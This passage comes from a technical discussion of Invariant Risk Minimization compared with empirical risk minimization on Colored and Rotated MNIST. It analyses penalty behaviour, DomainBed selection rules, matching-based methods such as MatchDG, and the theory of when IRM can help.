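The constant rule also has zero penalty. At a large $\lambda$, gradient descent won't leave it, because every short step away raises the weighted penalty by more than it lowers the loss. Suppose a network starts at the constant rule and gradually raises its shape score from 0 to 1.10. The whole move would lower the loss by 0.26. But halfway there, with a score of about 0.5, the network is underconfident in both environments and the penalty is 0.008, which adds about 745 to the objective when multiplied by 91,257.

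*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the experiment, reports that the most common failure was a network that gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy in all environments. This happened when the penalty was too heavy relative to the error. After many settings and various tricks, the reproduction passed 70% accuracy in training and 60% at test, but the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. In slides on their own IRM experiments, Choe, Ham and Park also warn that optimising IRMv1 can be highly unstable.

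*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports the same problem on two versions of Colored MNIST. IRMv1 trained with a plain penalty ended with a loss of 0.69 in training and at test, with no variation to two decimal places. That is $\ln 2$, the loss of a network that gives both classes a probability of one half and has learned nothing about digits. On one of the two versions ERM had a test loss of 1.44, so the constant network looks better if you compare only the losses. The original settings reduce this risk by keeping the penalty weight low early in training, so the network learns to use the image before the weight becomes large.

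### How much the environments must differ

In the formula above, the penalty on a colour rule depends on how far its confidence is from the true agreement rate in each environment. If the two rates are the same, a single confidence level can match both, and the penalty disappears. If they differ slightly, the penalty is small, because it grows roughly with the square of the gap between them.

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, measured the effect of the gap. They kept the average agreement between colour and label at 80% and moved the two training environments apart around that average. Colour was therefore always a better clue than shape on the pooled data, and ERM had no reason to stop using it. IRMv1 beat ERM as soon as there was any gap at all. It did better than chance once the gap reached 5 percentage points, and its accuracy kept rising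 with the gap until it came close to the 70.6% of their greyscale model. (In the original experiment the gap is 10 points.)

By the calculation above, with a gap of 5 points around 80%, the shape rule should beat the colour rule at any $\lambda$ above about 52. Choe and colleagues used the original training configuration, so a $\lambda$ that was too small is unlikely to explain the poor accuracy at small gaps. Imperfect optimisation and limited data are more plausible reasons. Grunenwald and colleagues saw much the same pattern in text experiments published in November 2026. With no gap, IRM behaved like ERM, and its accuracy on the shifted test data tended to rise as the gap widened.

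This limits the method in practice, because someone who collects data usually can't choose how much a shortcut varies between sources, especially if they don't know what the shortcut is. Choe and colleagues add in their slides that ERM could work just as well if the training examples are diverse enough. IRM is most useful when the shortcut varies enough to be detected but still predicts the label well on the pooled data.

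### When shape is less stable, or more reliable

In the original dataset, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Real features are rarely this consistent, so Choe and colleagues varied the rate of label flips between the two training environments, keeping the average at 25%, and left the colour rates unchanged.

A small difference in flip rates did not lower accuracy. IRMv1 scored 70.4% at test when the rates were 5 points apart and 66.2% when they were equal. Accuracy fell as the difference grew further, and was close to 50% at 10 points, the same as the gap in colour. Beyond that it fell towards the accuracy of ERM, which means that the network was now using colour.

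Choe and colleagues suggest that at the crossing point the network either discards both features or gives them equal weight, so they cancel out. The result supports Arjovsky and colleagues' expectation that IRM would tolerate small violations of invariance. It also shows that IRM learns whichever feature has the steadier relation to the label, even if that feature is the shortcut rather than the digit's shape.

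The label flips matter for another reason. Ramé and colleagues removed them, so that shape predicted the label perfectly in every environment, and kept the settings tuned for the noisy version:

| Label flips | ERM, training | ERM, test | IRM, training | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 65.6 |
| None | 99.0 | 91.8 | 96.4 | 82.2 |

Without the label flips, ERM beats IRM by almost 10 points on the reversed colours. Shape now predicts the training labels better than colour does, so minimising the training error is enough to make the network use it. Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated this in the dialogue that closes their paper, where they argue that if some predictor has zero error in every environment, aiming for zero training error is a reasonable way to find it. A fairer comparison would retune IRM for the clean labels, but the table still shows how much the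 original gain depended on the label noise. IRM's large advantage appears when the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the stable feature does.

### Colours that IRM cannot reject

Two further studies changed the colouring scheme in ways that left IRM little or nothing to detect.

In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a harder dataset called Colored MNIST Plus. It keeps the 25% label flips, but class 1 makes up 90% of the images in the first training environment and only 10% in the second. Of the three colours, green goes with class 1 in the first environment, blue with class 1 in the second, and red with class 0 in both. A parameter $\rho$ sets how often images get their usual colour. The test environment has equal classes and a different colour scheme, in which a model that relies on colour should score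 about 20%.

In this dataset, most green images come from the first environment and most red ones from the second, so an image's colour usually indicates its environment. Knowing the environment is enough to guess the class correctly 90% of the time, so a network can do well in training by recognising the environment.

IRM's constraint applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment, so it does not restrict features that identify the environment. The penalty formula shows this for a rule that outputs $+m$ for every image from the first environment and $-m$ for every image from the second. The derivative in the penalty is $m(s(m) - 0.9)$ in both environments, which is zero at $m = \ln 9$. The loss is then 0.33 per environment, against 0.56 for the shape rule. Neither rule incurs a penalty, so the shape rule has the higher total loss at every value of $\lambda$. The comparison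 is less clear-cut for a real network, which has to infer the environment from an imperfect clue.

Test accuracy fell as the colours became more reliable:

| $\rho$ | ERM | IRM | Greyscale model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30.2 | 58.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.85 | 27.8 | 50.6 | 73.5 |
| 0.90 | 24.6 | 49.3 | 73.6 |

IRM stays more than 20 points ahead of ERM throughout, but at the two higher settings it does no better than chance. Balancing the classes within each environment by repeating images of the rarer class did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues also built datasets intermediate between the original and their own, and IRM's accuracy declined gradually as the datasets became more like theirs. The original Colored MNIST does not expose this weakness because its two training environments have the same class proportions and nearly the same colours, so a single image gives almost no information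 about which environment it came from.

Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, gave each digit two colours of its own. For their test of IRM they kept two digits and tried two ways of dividing the data:

- four environments, in each of which every digit has one fixed colour
- two environments containing all the colours, with each digit's two colours in the ratio 60:40 in one and 40:60 in the other

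In both experiments, which used Arjovsky and colleagues' code, IRM did no better than ERM. Replacing the fully connected network with a convolutional one did not help, but a greyscale model worked perfectly.

No colour is shared between the two digits in training, so colour predicts the label perfectly in every environment, however the data are divided ($p = 1$ in the penalty formula). The 60:40 split changes how common each colour is but not how it relates to the label. Galstyan and colleagues thought that IRM should apply to their data, at least in theory. But a classifier based on colour is optimal in all the environments at once, so it satisfies IRM's definition as well as one based on shape does. Even perfect optimisation would not favour shape, so the failure doesn't count against IRMv1 as an approximation to IRM. It does show that the relation between colour and label has to change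 across environments, and that visibly different colours are not enough.

### Choosing the settings without test data

The remaining question is whether someone who had only the training environments could have found the settings behind the 2019 result. DomainBed gives a direct answer, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz scored the same sets of trained models under different selection rules. These are the accuracies from the 2021 conference version, with standard errors over three repetitions, when the test environment is the one with reversed colours:

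| How the settings were chosen | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 10.2 ± 0.3 |
| Leaving one training environment out | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 23.1 ± 10.7 |
| Oracle selection | 28.7 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 3.3 |

With training-environment validation, IRM's advantage disappears. Both methods score the same as a model that uses only colour, because colour is the better clue on the validation images too. The more successfully IRM removes colour, the lower its validation score. In the original experiment, the IRM network was 16.6 points less accurate than the ERM network on the training environments, so it would not have been selected by validation on similar data.

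DomainBed draws $\lambda$ evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1 and 100,000, so about 39% of the draws fall below 22, the value at which the best simple rule switches from colour to shape. About eight of the 20 settings in each search should therefore favour colour even if the optimiser works perfectly. Validation will pick one of these, or a run in which a larger penalty failed to remove colour.

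Leaving one training environment out has the same bias. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so a model that relies on colour scores 80% when trained on the first and tested on the second, and 90% when the two are swapped, which again averages 85%. IRM's score of 23.1% has a standard error of 10.7, so the three repetitions must have differed widely. The average is therefore weak evidence of any advantage over ERM.

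The rule can go wrong even when the reversed environment is among the training data. When the test environment is the one where colour predicts the label correctly for 90% of images, the figures for the two training environments are 80% and 10%. A model that learns to use colour in either training environment does very badly on the other. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so the rule may select settings under which the network hardly trains. That would explain why ERM scores 50.0% here, although it reaches 71.7% with training-environment validation.

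When the training data includes the reversed environment, colour predicts the label no better than chance across the pooled images, so ERM reaches 71.7% without any penalty. DomainBed's averages over all three test environments are therefore weak evidence about IRM. Under training-environment validation, they are 51.5% for ERM and 52.0% for IRM.

With oracle selection, IRM again leads ERM by about 30 points. The original lead was 50 points, but the two are only loosely comparable because DomainBed uses a convolutional network and tries only 20 settings. IRM's gain does not come only from picking the luckiest run, since ERM had the same access to test data and reached only 28.7%. The penalty does produce models that largely ignore colour, which ordinary training rarely does. But a user who had data from only the two original training environments and chose models by accuracy would have discarded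 them. To keep them, the user would need labelled images with reversed colours, or prior knowledge that colour was unreliable. A user with that knowledge could instead have converted the digits to greyscale, which scored 73.0%.

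## Accuracy on rotated digits

On the coloured digits, oracle selection turned up IRM models that beat ERM by about 30 points. The same procedure finds nothing comparable on the rotated digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report these accuracies for each held-out angle, in per cent, with standard errors over three repetitions:

| Held-out angle | Training-environment validation, ERM | Training-environment validation, IRM | Leaving one out, ERM | Leaving one out, IRM | Oracle, ERM | Oracle, IRM |
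|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95.9 ± 0.1 | 95.5 ± 0.1 | 95.3 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 95.3 ± 0.2 | 94.9 ± 0.6 |
| 15° | 98.9 ± 0.0 | 98.8 ± 0.2 | 98.9 ± 0.1 | 98.2 ± 0.2 | 98.7 ± 0.1 | 98.7 ± 0.2 |
| 30° | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 98.7 ± 0.1 | 98.9 ± 0.1 | 98.7 ± 0.1 | 98.9 ± 0.1 | 98.6 ± 0.1 |
| 45° | 98.9 ± 0.0 | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 96.6 ± 1.5 | 98.7 ± 0.2 | 98.6 ± 0.2 |
| 60° | 98.9 ± 0.0 | 98.7 ± 0.0 | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 98.9 ± 0.0 | 98.7 ± 0.1 |
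| 75° | 96.4 ± 0.0 | 95.9 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 0.2 | 95.8 ± 0.1 | 96.2 ± 0.2 | 95.2 ± 0.3 |
| Average | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 97.7 ± 0.0 | 97.0 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 0.1 | 97.5 ± 0.2 |

IRM scores below ERM in 17 of the 18 comparisons and ties in the other, but most of the gaps are tiny. The largest gap is at 45° when the settings are chosen by leaving out one training environment. It accounts for half of the 0.7-point difference between the averages under that rule. IRM's standard error there is 1.5, which would fit two repetitions at about 98% and one at about 94%, so a single bad run may explain the gap.

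Other methods sometimes failed this way too. SagNet, which randomises the style of images during training, scored 96.3% at 75° under training-environment validation but 74.2% under the leave-one-out rule, with a standard error of 16.5.

ERM does slightly worse under oracle selection than under training-environment validation, even though oracle selection uses test data. This may be partly because oracle selection is limited to the final step of each run, while training-environment validation also allows earlier steps.

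### Why 0° and 75° are harder

ERM's error rate is 4.1% when DomainBed holds out 0° from training and 3.6% when it holds out 75°, but only 1.1% or 1.2% for the angles in between. The network can interpolate to 30° because it trains on digits at 15° and 45°. It has to extrapolate to 0°, since the nearest training digits are at 15° and there are none on the other side.

This loss of accuracy depends partly on the amount of data. In *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) also ran ERM on the older version of the dataset, with 1,000 digits per angle and a small network. ERM scored 88.2% at 0° and 85.6% at 75°, but between 97.0% and 98.6% at the middle angles.

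Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether any features ignore rotation and still identify the digit. No such features exist for a half turn, which turns a 6 into a 9, but the dataset's rotations stop at 75°. They also ask whether the best achievable accuracy is the accuracy on new images from the training environments. If ERM is already close to that limit at the middle angles, a perfect method could gain about 3 points at the smallest and largest angles. This would raise the average from ERM's 98.0% to about 98.9%, so any method has very little room to show an advantage.

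### Reading a gap of 0.3 points

DomainBed tests each model on about 9,300 images per angle, so a difference of 0.3 points is about 28 images. The standard errors help show whether this could be chance, but they are rough because each comes from only three repetitions. With so few repetitions, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is somewhere between 2.8 and 4.3 standard errors. The gap is about three standard errors under training-environment validation, which is borderline, and less than 1.5 under oracle selection.

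The consistent direction of the difference is slightly stronger evidence. If the two methods were equally good, the same one would score higher at all six angles about once in 32 tries. This assumes the six comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true because their training data overlap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran significance tests but report only that no method was significantly better than ERM, not whether any was significantly worse.

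Changing the selection rule alone moves ERM's average between 97.7% and 98.0%, as much as the usual gap between ERM and IRM. Published figures for the same six-angle setup also differ by a few tenths of a point:

- Mahajan and colleagues list ERM at 98.0% and IRM at 97.9%, with the IRM figures taken from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 report. In that list IRM is ahead at 0°, by 95.9% to 95.6%, and behind at 75°, by 95.5% to 96.7%.
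- Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive ACE*, also give IRM an average of 97.9%, with 96.0% at 0° and 95.7% at 75°.
- Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, give 97.5% for IRM and 97.8% for ERM, the same as DomainBed's oracle figures.

We can't reliably say which method is better at any particular angle. IRM shows no advantage on this dataset and may be a few tenths of a point worse.

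Methods barely differ on Rotated MNIST, where the 22 that Dong and colleagues compare all score between 97.4% and 98.1%. Their own method, which aligns both features and gradients across environments, raises average accuracy from ERM's 57.8% to 72.0% on Colored MNIST, but only from 97.8% to 98.0% on the rotated digits.

### How IRM can imitate ERM

About one in six of the penalty weights DomainBed draws is below 1, where IRM is practically the same as ERM. In the coloured-digit calculation, a weight of 1 adds only about 1% to the objective of the best pooled rule. A search of 20 draws has a 97% chance of including at least one weight below 1, and includes three on average.

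The search also varies the length of a warm-up period, from 1 to 10,000 steps, during which the penalty weight stays low. A DomainBed run on these digits normally lasts 5,000 steps, so in about 7% of the draws the warm-up is longer than the run and the full penalty never applies.

If stronger penalties reduce accuracy on the training angles, validation on the training environments will select an IRM model with a weak penalty, which is nearly the same as ERM. A tie between IRM and ERM under this selection rule therefore provides little evidence about how IRM performs with a strong penalty.

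Oracle selection is more informative because it could have selected a model trained with a strong penalty, as it evidently did on the coloured digits, if such a penalty had helped at the held-out angle. The search included many large penalty weights, but the selected IRM models did no better than ERM.

The hyperparameter search may explain why IRM is slightly behind. ERM has only a learning rate and a batch size to tune, so all 20 draws go towards finding a good pair. IRM also has a penalty weight and a warm-up to tune. If some penalty weights make training worse, IRM has fewer useful attempts at the other settings. This could produce a deficit of 0.3 points even if the best possible IRM model were as good as the best ERM model.

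### Widening the distance between training and test angles

DomainBed leaves so little room for improvement that a useful method could have gone unnoticed. The main experiment by Mahajan and colleagues leaves far more room, because it uses the version that holds out 0° and 90° together. With all five training angles, each test angle is 15° from the nearest training angle. With only 30°, 45° and 60°, that distance is 30°. With only 30° and 45°, it is 30° for the upright digits and 45° for the digits rotated by 90°.

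Mahajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on 2,000 digits per training angle. The test digits were different images from the training digits. They chose all settings using only data from the training angles. They repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 10,000 training images per angle. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs.

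| Images | Training angles | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0 ± 0.1 | 92.8 ± 0.5 |
| Digits | 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 75.7 ± 1.1 |
| Digits | 30°, 45° | 59.7 ± 1.8 | 59.5 ± 2.6 |
| Clothing | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 77.9 ± 0.1 | 77.8 ± 0.0 |
| Clothing | 30°, 45°, 60° | 36.1 ± 1.9 | 37.8 ± 1.9 |
| Clothing | 30°, 45° | 26.1 ± 1.1 | 26.6 ± 1.1 |

ERM's accuracy on the digits falls by 33 points from the easiest version to the hardest, and IRM's stays within half a point of it throughout. IRM's largest lead is 1.7 points, on clothing with three training angles, but that is only about one standard error of the difference. IRM had room to improve on ERM when 40% of the test digits were misclassified, but it did not, so the tie in DomainBed is not just a ceiling effect.

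This experiment has its own weakness, in that Mahajan and colleagues tried only small penalty weights, from 0.05 to 5. Validation selected 1 for the digits and 0.05 for the clothing, whereas the original coloured-digit experiment used about 91,000. A weight of 0.05 probably makes IRM almost identical to ERM, so the tie on clothing is particularly weak evidence. DomainBed tried large weights, but only on the easier task, so neither study tests a strong penalty on a difficult extrapolation. However, a larger weight might have had little effect, because Mahajan and colleagues also found that IRM's penalty shrinks under ordinary training on these images.

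### Matching images of the same digit

Other methods did improve on ERM with the same images. Mahajan and colleagues start from the idea of an *object*, a set of inputs that share the features that determine the label. One handwritten 7 photographed at five angles is one object. A good representation should be the same for all five pictures, so they penalise the distance between them:

$$\sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{(j,k)} \left\| \Phi(x_j) - \Phi(x_k) \right\|$$

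The second sum runs over matched pairs of images from different environments. The classification error has to stay in the objective because a network that gives every image the same features would also have zero distance between matched images. In the experiments, $\Phi$ is the output of the last layer, so the penalty pushes the network to give matched images the same output.

Matching whole classes, so that the 7s as a group have the same features at every angle, is not enough, as a small counterexample from Mahajan and colleagues shows. A hidden feature $x_c$ determines the label, which is 1 when $x_c \geq 0$. The inputs are $x_1 = x_c + \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 0 at test. In the first environment, $x_c$ is spread evenly over $(1, 3)$ for class 1 and $(-2, 0)$ for class 0. In the second, the ranges are $(0, 2)$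 and $(-3, -1)$.

The differences in $x_c$ and $\alpha$ cancel, so $x_1$ covers $(2, 4)$ for class 1 and $(-1, 1)$ for class 0 in both training environments. Class-wise matching therefore accepts $x_1$, and a threshold at 1.5 classifies all the training data correctly. At test, $x_c$ lies in $(0, 2)$ for class 1 and $(-2, 0)$ for class 0, so the threshold classifies only a quarter of class 1 correctly and overall accuracy drops to 62.5%. The feature $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $x_c$ and always classifies correctly, but class-wise matching rejects it because its distribution within each class differs between the training environments.

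Matching individual objects requires knowing which images belong together. Mahajan and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the pairs. **Random matching** pairs each image with any image of the same class at another angle. **Known pairs** use the true counterpart, the same digit at another angle. Their own method, MatchDG, has to find the pairs itself:

1. Start with random pairs of the same class from different environments.
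2. Train a network to bring the features of each pair closer together and to push images of different classes apart.
3. Every few passes through the data, pair each image again with its nearest neighbour of the same class in another environment, as measured by the new features.
4. When this training ends, fix the pairs and train a fresh network on the objective above.

The method assumes that two images of the same class resemble each other more than two images of different classes do in the features that matter. Using a separate network for the last step keeps the classification error from influencing the choice of pairs.

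| Images | Training angles | ERM | Random matching | MatchDG | Known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Digits | 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| Digits | 30°, 45° | 59.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| Clothing | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 77.9 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| Clothing | 30°, 45°, 60° | 36.1 | 38.4 | 43.8 | 54.0 |
| Clothing | 30°, 45° | 26.1 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 41.8 |

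With two training angles, MatchDG improves on ERM by 10 points on the digits, and using known pairs improves on it by almost 21. The standard deviations are below 2 points in both cases, so the gains are far too large to be due to chance. The training images therefore contain information about rotation that neither ERM nor IRM uses.

IRM receives each image's label and environment, but not the information that a particular 7 at 30° is the same 7 as one at 45°. Known pairs add this information, which shows what rotation does to an image while everything else stays the same. Mahajan and colleagues call the version with known pairs an oracle, though the pairs come only from the training angles and it uses no test data. Few real datasets come with such pairs unless someone made them by transforming images, and a person who knows the transformation could generate more angles to train on instead.

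MatchDG receives the same information as IRM, so its gains are the fairer comparison. On the digits, 29% of its pairs were true counterparts, compared with 16% for pairs matched on an ERM network's features. For 64% of images, the true counterpart was among the ten nearest candidates. Accuracy rose with the share of correct pairs. When Mahajan and colleagues made 25%, 50% and 75% of the pairs correct and chose the rest at random, accuracy with five training angles was 93.8%, 94.0% and 94.7%. Making all the pairs correct raised it to 96.0%, the largest of the three increases.

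MatchDG's advantage disappears in DomainBed's version of the dataset, where it averages 97.6% and ERM averages 98.0%. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the small network used there finds poorer pairs. Another likely reason is that each handwritten digit appears at only one angle in DomainBed, so it has no true counterpart at another angle. ERM also has more distinct digits to learn from.

Even perfect pairs don't guarantee accuracy at new angles. Mahajan and colleagues' matching theorem assumes that the environment affects images with some randomness, but rotation by a fixed angle has none. With training angles of 0° and 30°, a network could learn to turn the 30° digits back by 30°. Every pair would then match perfectly, but the network would have learned nothing about 60°. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that limits on model size discourage this solution, and that with more training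 angles a single general solution becomes easier to learn than a separate correction for each angle. Known pairs do work better with five training angles than with two, but the test angles are also closer to the training angles in that case, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the improvement.

### Perturbing the classifier

Accuracy at a new angle depends on the features and also on the particular classifier that training puts on top of them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, separate the two. They call a training environment $S$ *transferable* to a target environment $T$ if every classifier that is nearly optimal on $S$ is also nearly optimal on $T$:

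$$\{h : \epsilon_S(h) \leq \epsilon_S^* + \delta_S\} \subseteq \{h : \epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_T^* + \delta_T\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error of a classifier $h$, $\epsilon^*$ is the lowest error any classifier can reach, and the two $\delta$s set how far above $\epsilon^*$ an error can be and still count as nearly optimal. The requirement is stricter than IRM's, which needs only one classifier that is optimal in every training environment. Zhang and colleagues argue for the stricter version because someone with only training data has no way to choose between two classifiers that do equally well on it.

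Zhang and colleagues search for a bad classifier because nobody can check every good one. They train a network as usual, with upright digits as the target and the other five angles as training environments. They then keep the features fixed and adjust only the final linear classifier, within a set distance of its trained weights. Each adjustment widens the gap between the highest and lowest error across environments. The search uses labelled target data, which is acceptable because it evaluates the features rather than training them.

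For ERM, the search found classifiers whose accuracy stayed high on a training angle but was much lower at 0°. For DANN, which trains features to hide which environment an image came from, accuracy fell by about 10 points at 0° when it fell by about 2 points on a training angle. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, was more stable.

Ordinary test accuracy barely reflects this difference. In DomainBed, under training-environment validation, ERM scores 95.9% at 0°, CORAL 95.8% and DANN 95.0%. Methods with nearly equal accuracy on rotated digits can therefore learn features of quite different quality, and the same may be true of ERM and IRM, whose scores are tied.

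The test measures a worst case, because it searches for a classifier that fails at 0° and ordinary training doesn't. The effect of the distance limit also depends on the scale of the features. If one network's features are ten times as large as another's, the same change to the classifier alters its outputs ten times as much. Comparing the accuracy lost at 0° with the accuracy lost at a training angle, as in the DANN figures, is less sensitive to feature scale than comparing methods at a fixed distance.

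Zhang and colleagues also used the search for training, by adding the widest gap it finds to the training loss. This method was about as stable as CORAL on the rotated digits, but each update needs 20 to 30 extra steps to find the bad classifier.

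## Why colour and rotation give different results

IRM can improve on ERM only if the network that ERM finds violates IRM's condition that a single classifier be optimal in every training environment. On the coloured digits it does, because the network relies on colour. On the rotated digits, ERM comes close to satisfying the condition without any penalty. The argument has four steps:

1. The angle does not predict the digit. Every environment contains the ten digits in about the same proportions, so a network that knew only the angle would be right about one time in ten. ERM has no shortcut to learn.
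2. The shape determines the label almost completely, because the dataset flips no labels and few MNIST digits are unreadable.
3. One network can read all the training angles. In DomainBed, ERM gets 98.9% of the digits right even at 45° when that angle is absent from training.
4. A network that is right and confident on nearly every training image is close to optimal in every training environment at once, which is all that IRM requires.

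### How the penalty vanishes

The formula from the coloured digits gives the size of the penalty that remains. For a rule that is right with probability $p$ and outputs a logit of size $m$, the derivative in the penalty is $m(s(m) - p)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid function. If the rule is always right, $p = 1$ and the penalty becomes

$$m^2\,(1 - s(m))^2 = m^2\, s(-m)^2$$

Here $m$ is the *margin*, the amount by which the network's output for the correct class exceeds its output for a wrong one. Rotated MNIST has ten classes, so suppose the margin is the same for all nine wrong digits. The network then gives those digits a total probability of $p = 9e^{-m}/(1 + 9e^{-m})$, and the penalty is $(mp)^2$.

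| Margin $m$ | Penalty, two classes | Penalty, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.00002 |

The best colour-only rule on Colored MNIST has a penalty of about 0.0075 in each environment. On rotated digits, by contrast, ERM keeps raising the margin because this lowers the training error, and the penalty disappears as the margin grows.

As on the coloured digits, a heavy penalty weight can trap a network whose margins start near zero. The two-class penalty peaks at 0.078, at a margin of about 1.28. Multiplied by the original weight, this peak becomes a barrier of about 7,000 per environment. Past it, the penalty only pushes the network towards larger margins, as ERM already does. This may partly explain why IRM fell almost 10 points behind ERM when Ramé and colleagues removed the label flips from Colored MNIST and kept the original settings.

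Mahajan and colleagues trained networks on rotated digits and rotated clothing with plain ERM, which has no penalty term, and tracked both IRM's penalty and their own matching penalty during training. IRM's penalty approached zero as the training error did, but the matching penalty did not go to zero even after the network had classified every training image correctly. A network can classify two images of a 7 correctly while giving them quite different outputs, so matching could still correct those differences after ERM training, while IRM had almost nothing left to correct.

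IRM's penalty can vanish on coloured digits too, and Mahajan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that ERM can minimise it on Colored MNIST. To reach zero training error there, a network has to memorise the images whose labels neither shape nor colour explains. ERM reached only 87.4% accuracy on the training environments in the original experiment, so it was far from memorising all of those images. IRM's success on Colored MNIST therefore also depends on the network not yet having fitted the label noise.

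Arjovsky and colleagues say that ERM suits problems where zero error is attainable, but that training to zero error leads towards a good rule only for the kinds of input that the training environments cover. Extending the rule to all environments would take data from a great many of them. They also argue that the relation between image and label is usually stable when people label images by looking at them, which would explain why ERM has worked well on such tasks. Rotated MNIST is a task of this kind, unlike Colored MNIST, where some labels are flipped at random.

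### Why the training angles give no information about a new one

The loss and the penalty are both averages over training images. If two networks give identical outputs for every digit at 15° to 75°, they have the same loss and the same penalty, even if one classifies upright digits correctly and the other does no better than chance. IRM's objective is therefore the same for both at any value of $\lambda$. Which of the two training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the path of gradient descent, as it does under ERM.

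IRM's definition has the same gap because it compares average labels only for feature values that occur in more than one environment. If the features record the angle, no value occurs in two environments, so there is nothing to compare. A network could then use separate rules for each training angle and still satisfy the definition. A network that only turns images at the training angles back to upright, which Mahajan and colleagues describe as a danger for matching, would also satisfy it.

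The training and test environments of Colored MNIST contain the same kinds of images in different proportions. Colour and shape indicate the same class in 65% of images in the first training environment, 70% in the second and 30% at test. A network that learns to follow shape on the training images where the two disagree has already learned what the test requires. In rotated MNIST, a network trained on digits at 15° and 30° never sees the upright digits it is tested on.

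Arjovsky and colleagues suggest why IRM might work even when environments don't overlap. A simple relation that holds in each training environment separately may also hold where there are no data, and IRM keeps the relation simple by using a linear classifier on top of the representation. In IRMv1, however, that classifier is the fixed number 1.0 and the representation is the entire network, so the classifier's simplicity doesn't limit what the network does with an unfamiliar angle.

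It is also unclear what the network should learn to ignore, a difficulty raised by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's question about rotation-invariant features. A network that ignored all rotations would have to guess between 6 and 9. These two digits make up about a fifth of the dataset, so guessing could lower accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

The 6s and 9s remain distinct at the angles in the dataset. The 6s are rotated by 0° to 75°, and the 9s look like 6s rotated by 180° to 255°, which leaves a gap of 105° on either side. Features that separate the two digits must therefore encode rough orientation while ignoring rotations of up to 75°. The training data show that a 6 rotated by 75° is still a 6, but not how much further it can turn before its label changes. IRM cannot discover that limit, though someone who knows how people read digits can supply it.

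### When the whole image predicts the label equally well everywhere

A more general version of this argument doesn't need almost noise-free labels. Suppose the probability of each label given the whole image is the same in every environment, which is the covariate shift described earlier. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, ERM learns exactly those probabilities. Rescaling the outputs can't improve the predictions in any environment, so the penalty is zero. No other predictor has a lower training error, so IRM selects the same one.

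Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, extend this to finite data. They consider a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors that includes the right one, and a version of IRM that allows a penalty of up to $\epsilon$. The loss is squared error and never exceeds $L$, and its derivative with respect to the dummy classifier never exceeds $L'$ in size. They ask how many examples are enough to come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

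$$n_{\text{ERM}} > \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2} \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

$$n_{\text{IRM}} > \max\left\{ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2} \ln\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\; \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta} \right\}$$

The second term in the IRM bound doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so the first term is larger when $\mathcal{H}$ is big enough. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithms are 17.5 for ERM and 18.2 for IRM, a difference of 4%. Both bounds give a sufficient number of examples, and either method might need fewer. They show that IRM doesn't require a much larger sample under covariate shift, but not which method does better on a given dataset.

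The theorem doesn't fully cover rotated digits, because it assumes that every environment contains every possible input, and the 15° environment contains no upright digits. The same reasoning still explains why the two methods tie at the training angles, but it doesn't guarantee that both will then work in a new environment. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and Rotated MNIST is a case of diversity shift that the theorem doesn't cover.

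The outcome is different when an input feature is an effect of the label, or when it shares a hidden cause with the label. For linear and polynomial models with enough environments, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM approaches the right predictor as data accumulate, while ERM can remain biased even with unlimited data. They tested both cases, and covariate shift, on four versions of Colored MNIST:

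- In the **selection** version, they flip no labels. They colour the digits at random and then keep or discard images, so that colour agrees with the label for 90% and 80% of the images in training and 10% at test.
- In the **effect** version, which is the original dataset, colour follows the label.
- In the **hidden-cause** version, colour follows the label flip, so it hints at whether the label departs from the shape.
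- In the **mixed** version, colour follows the label with probability 0.8 and the flip otherwise.

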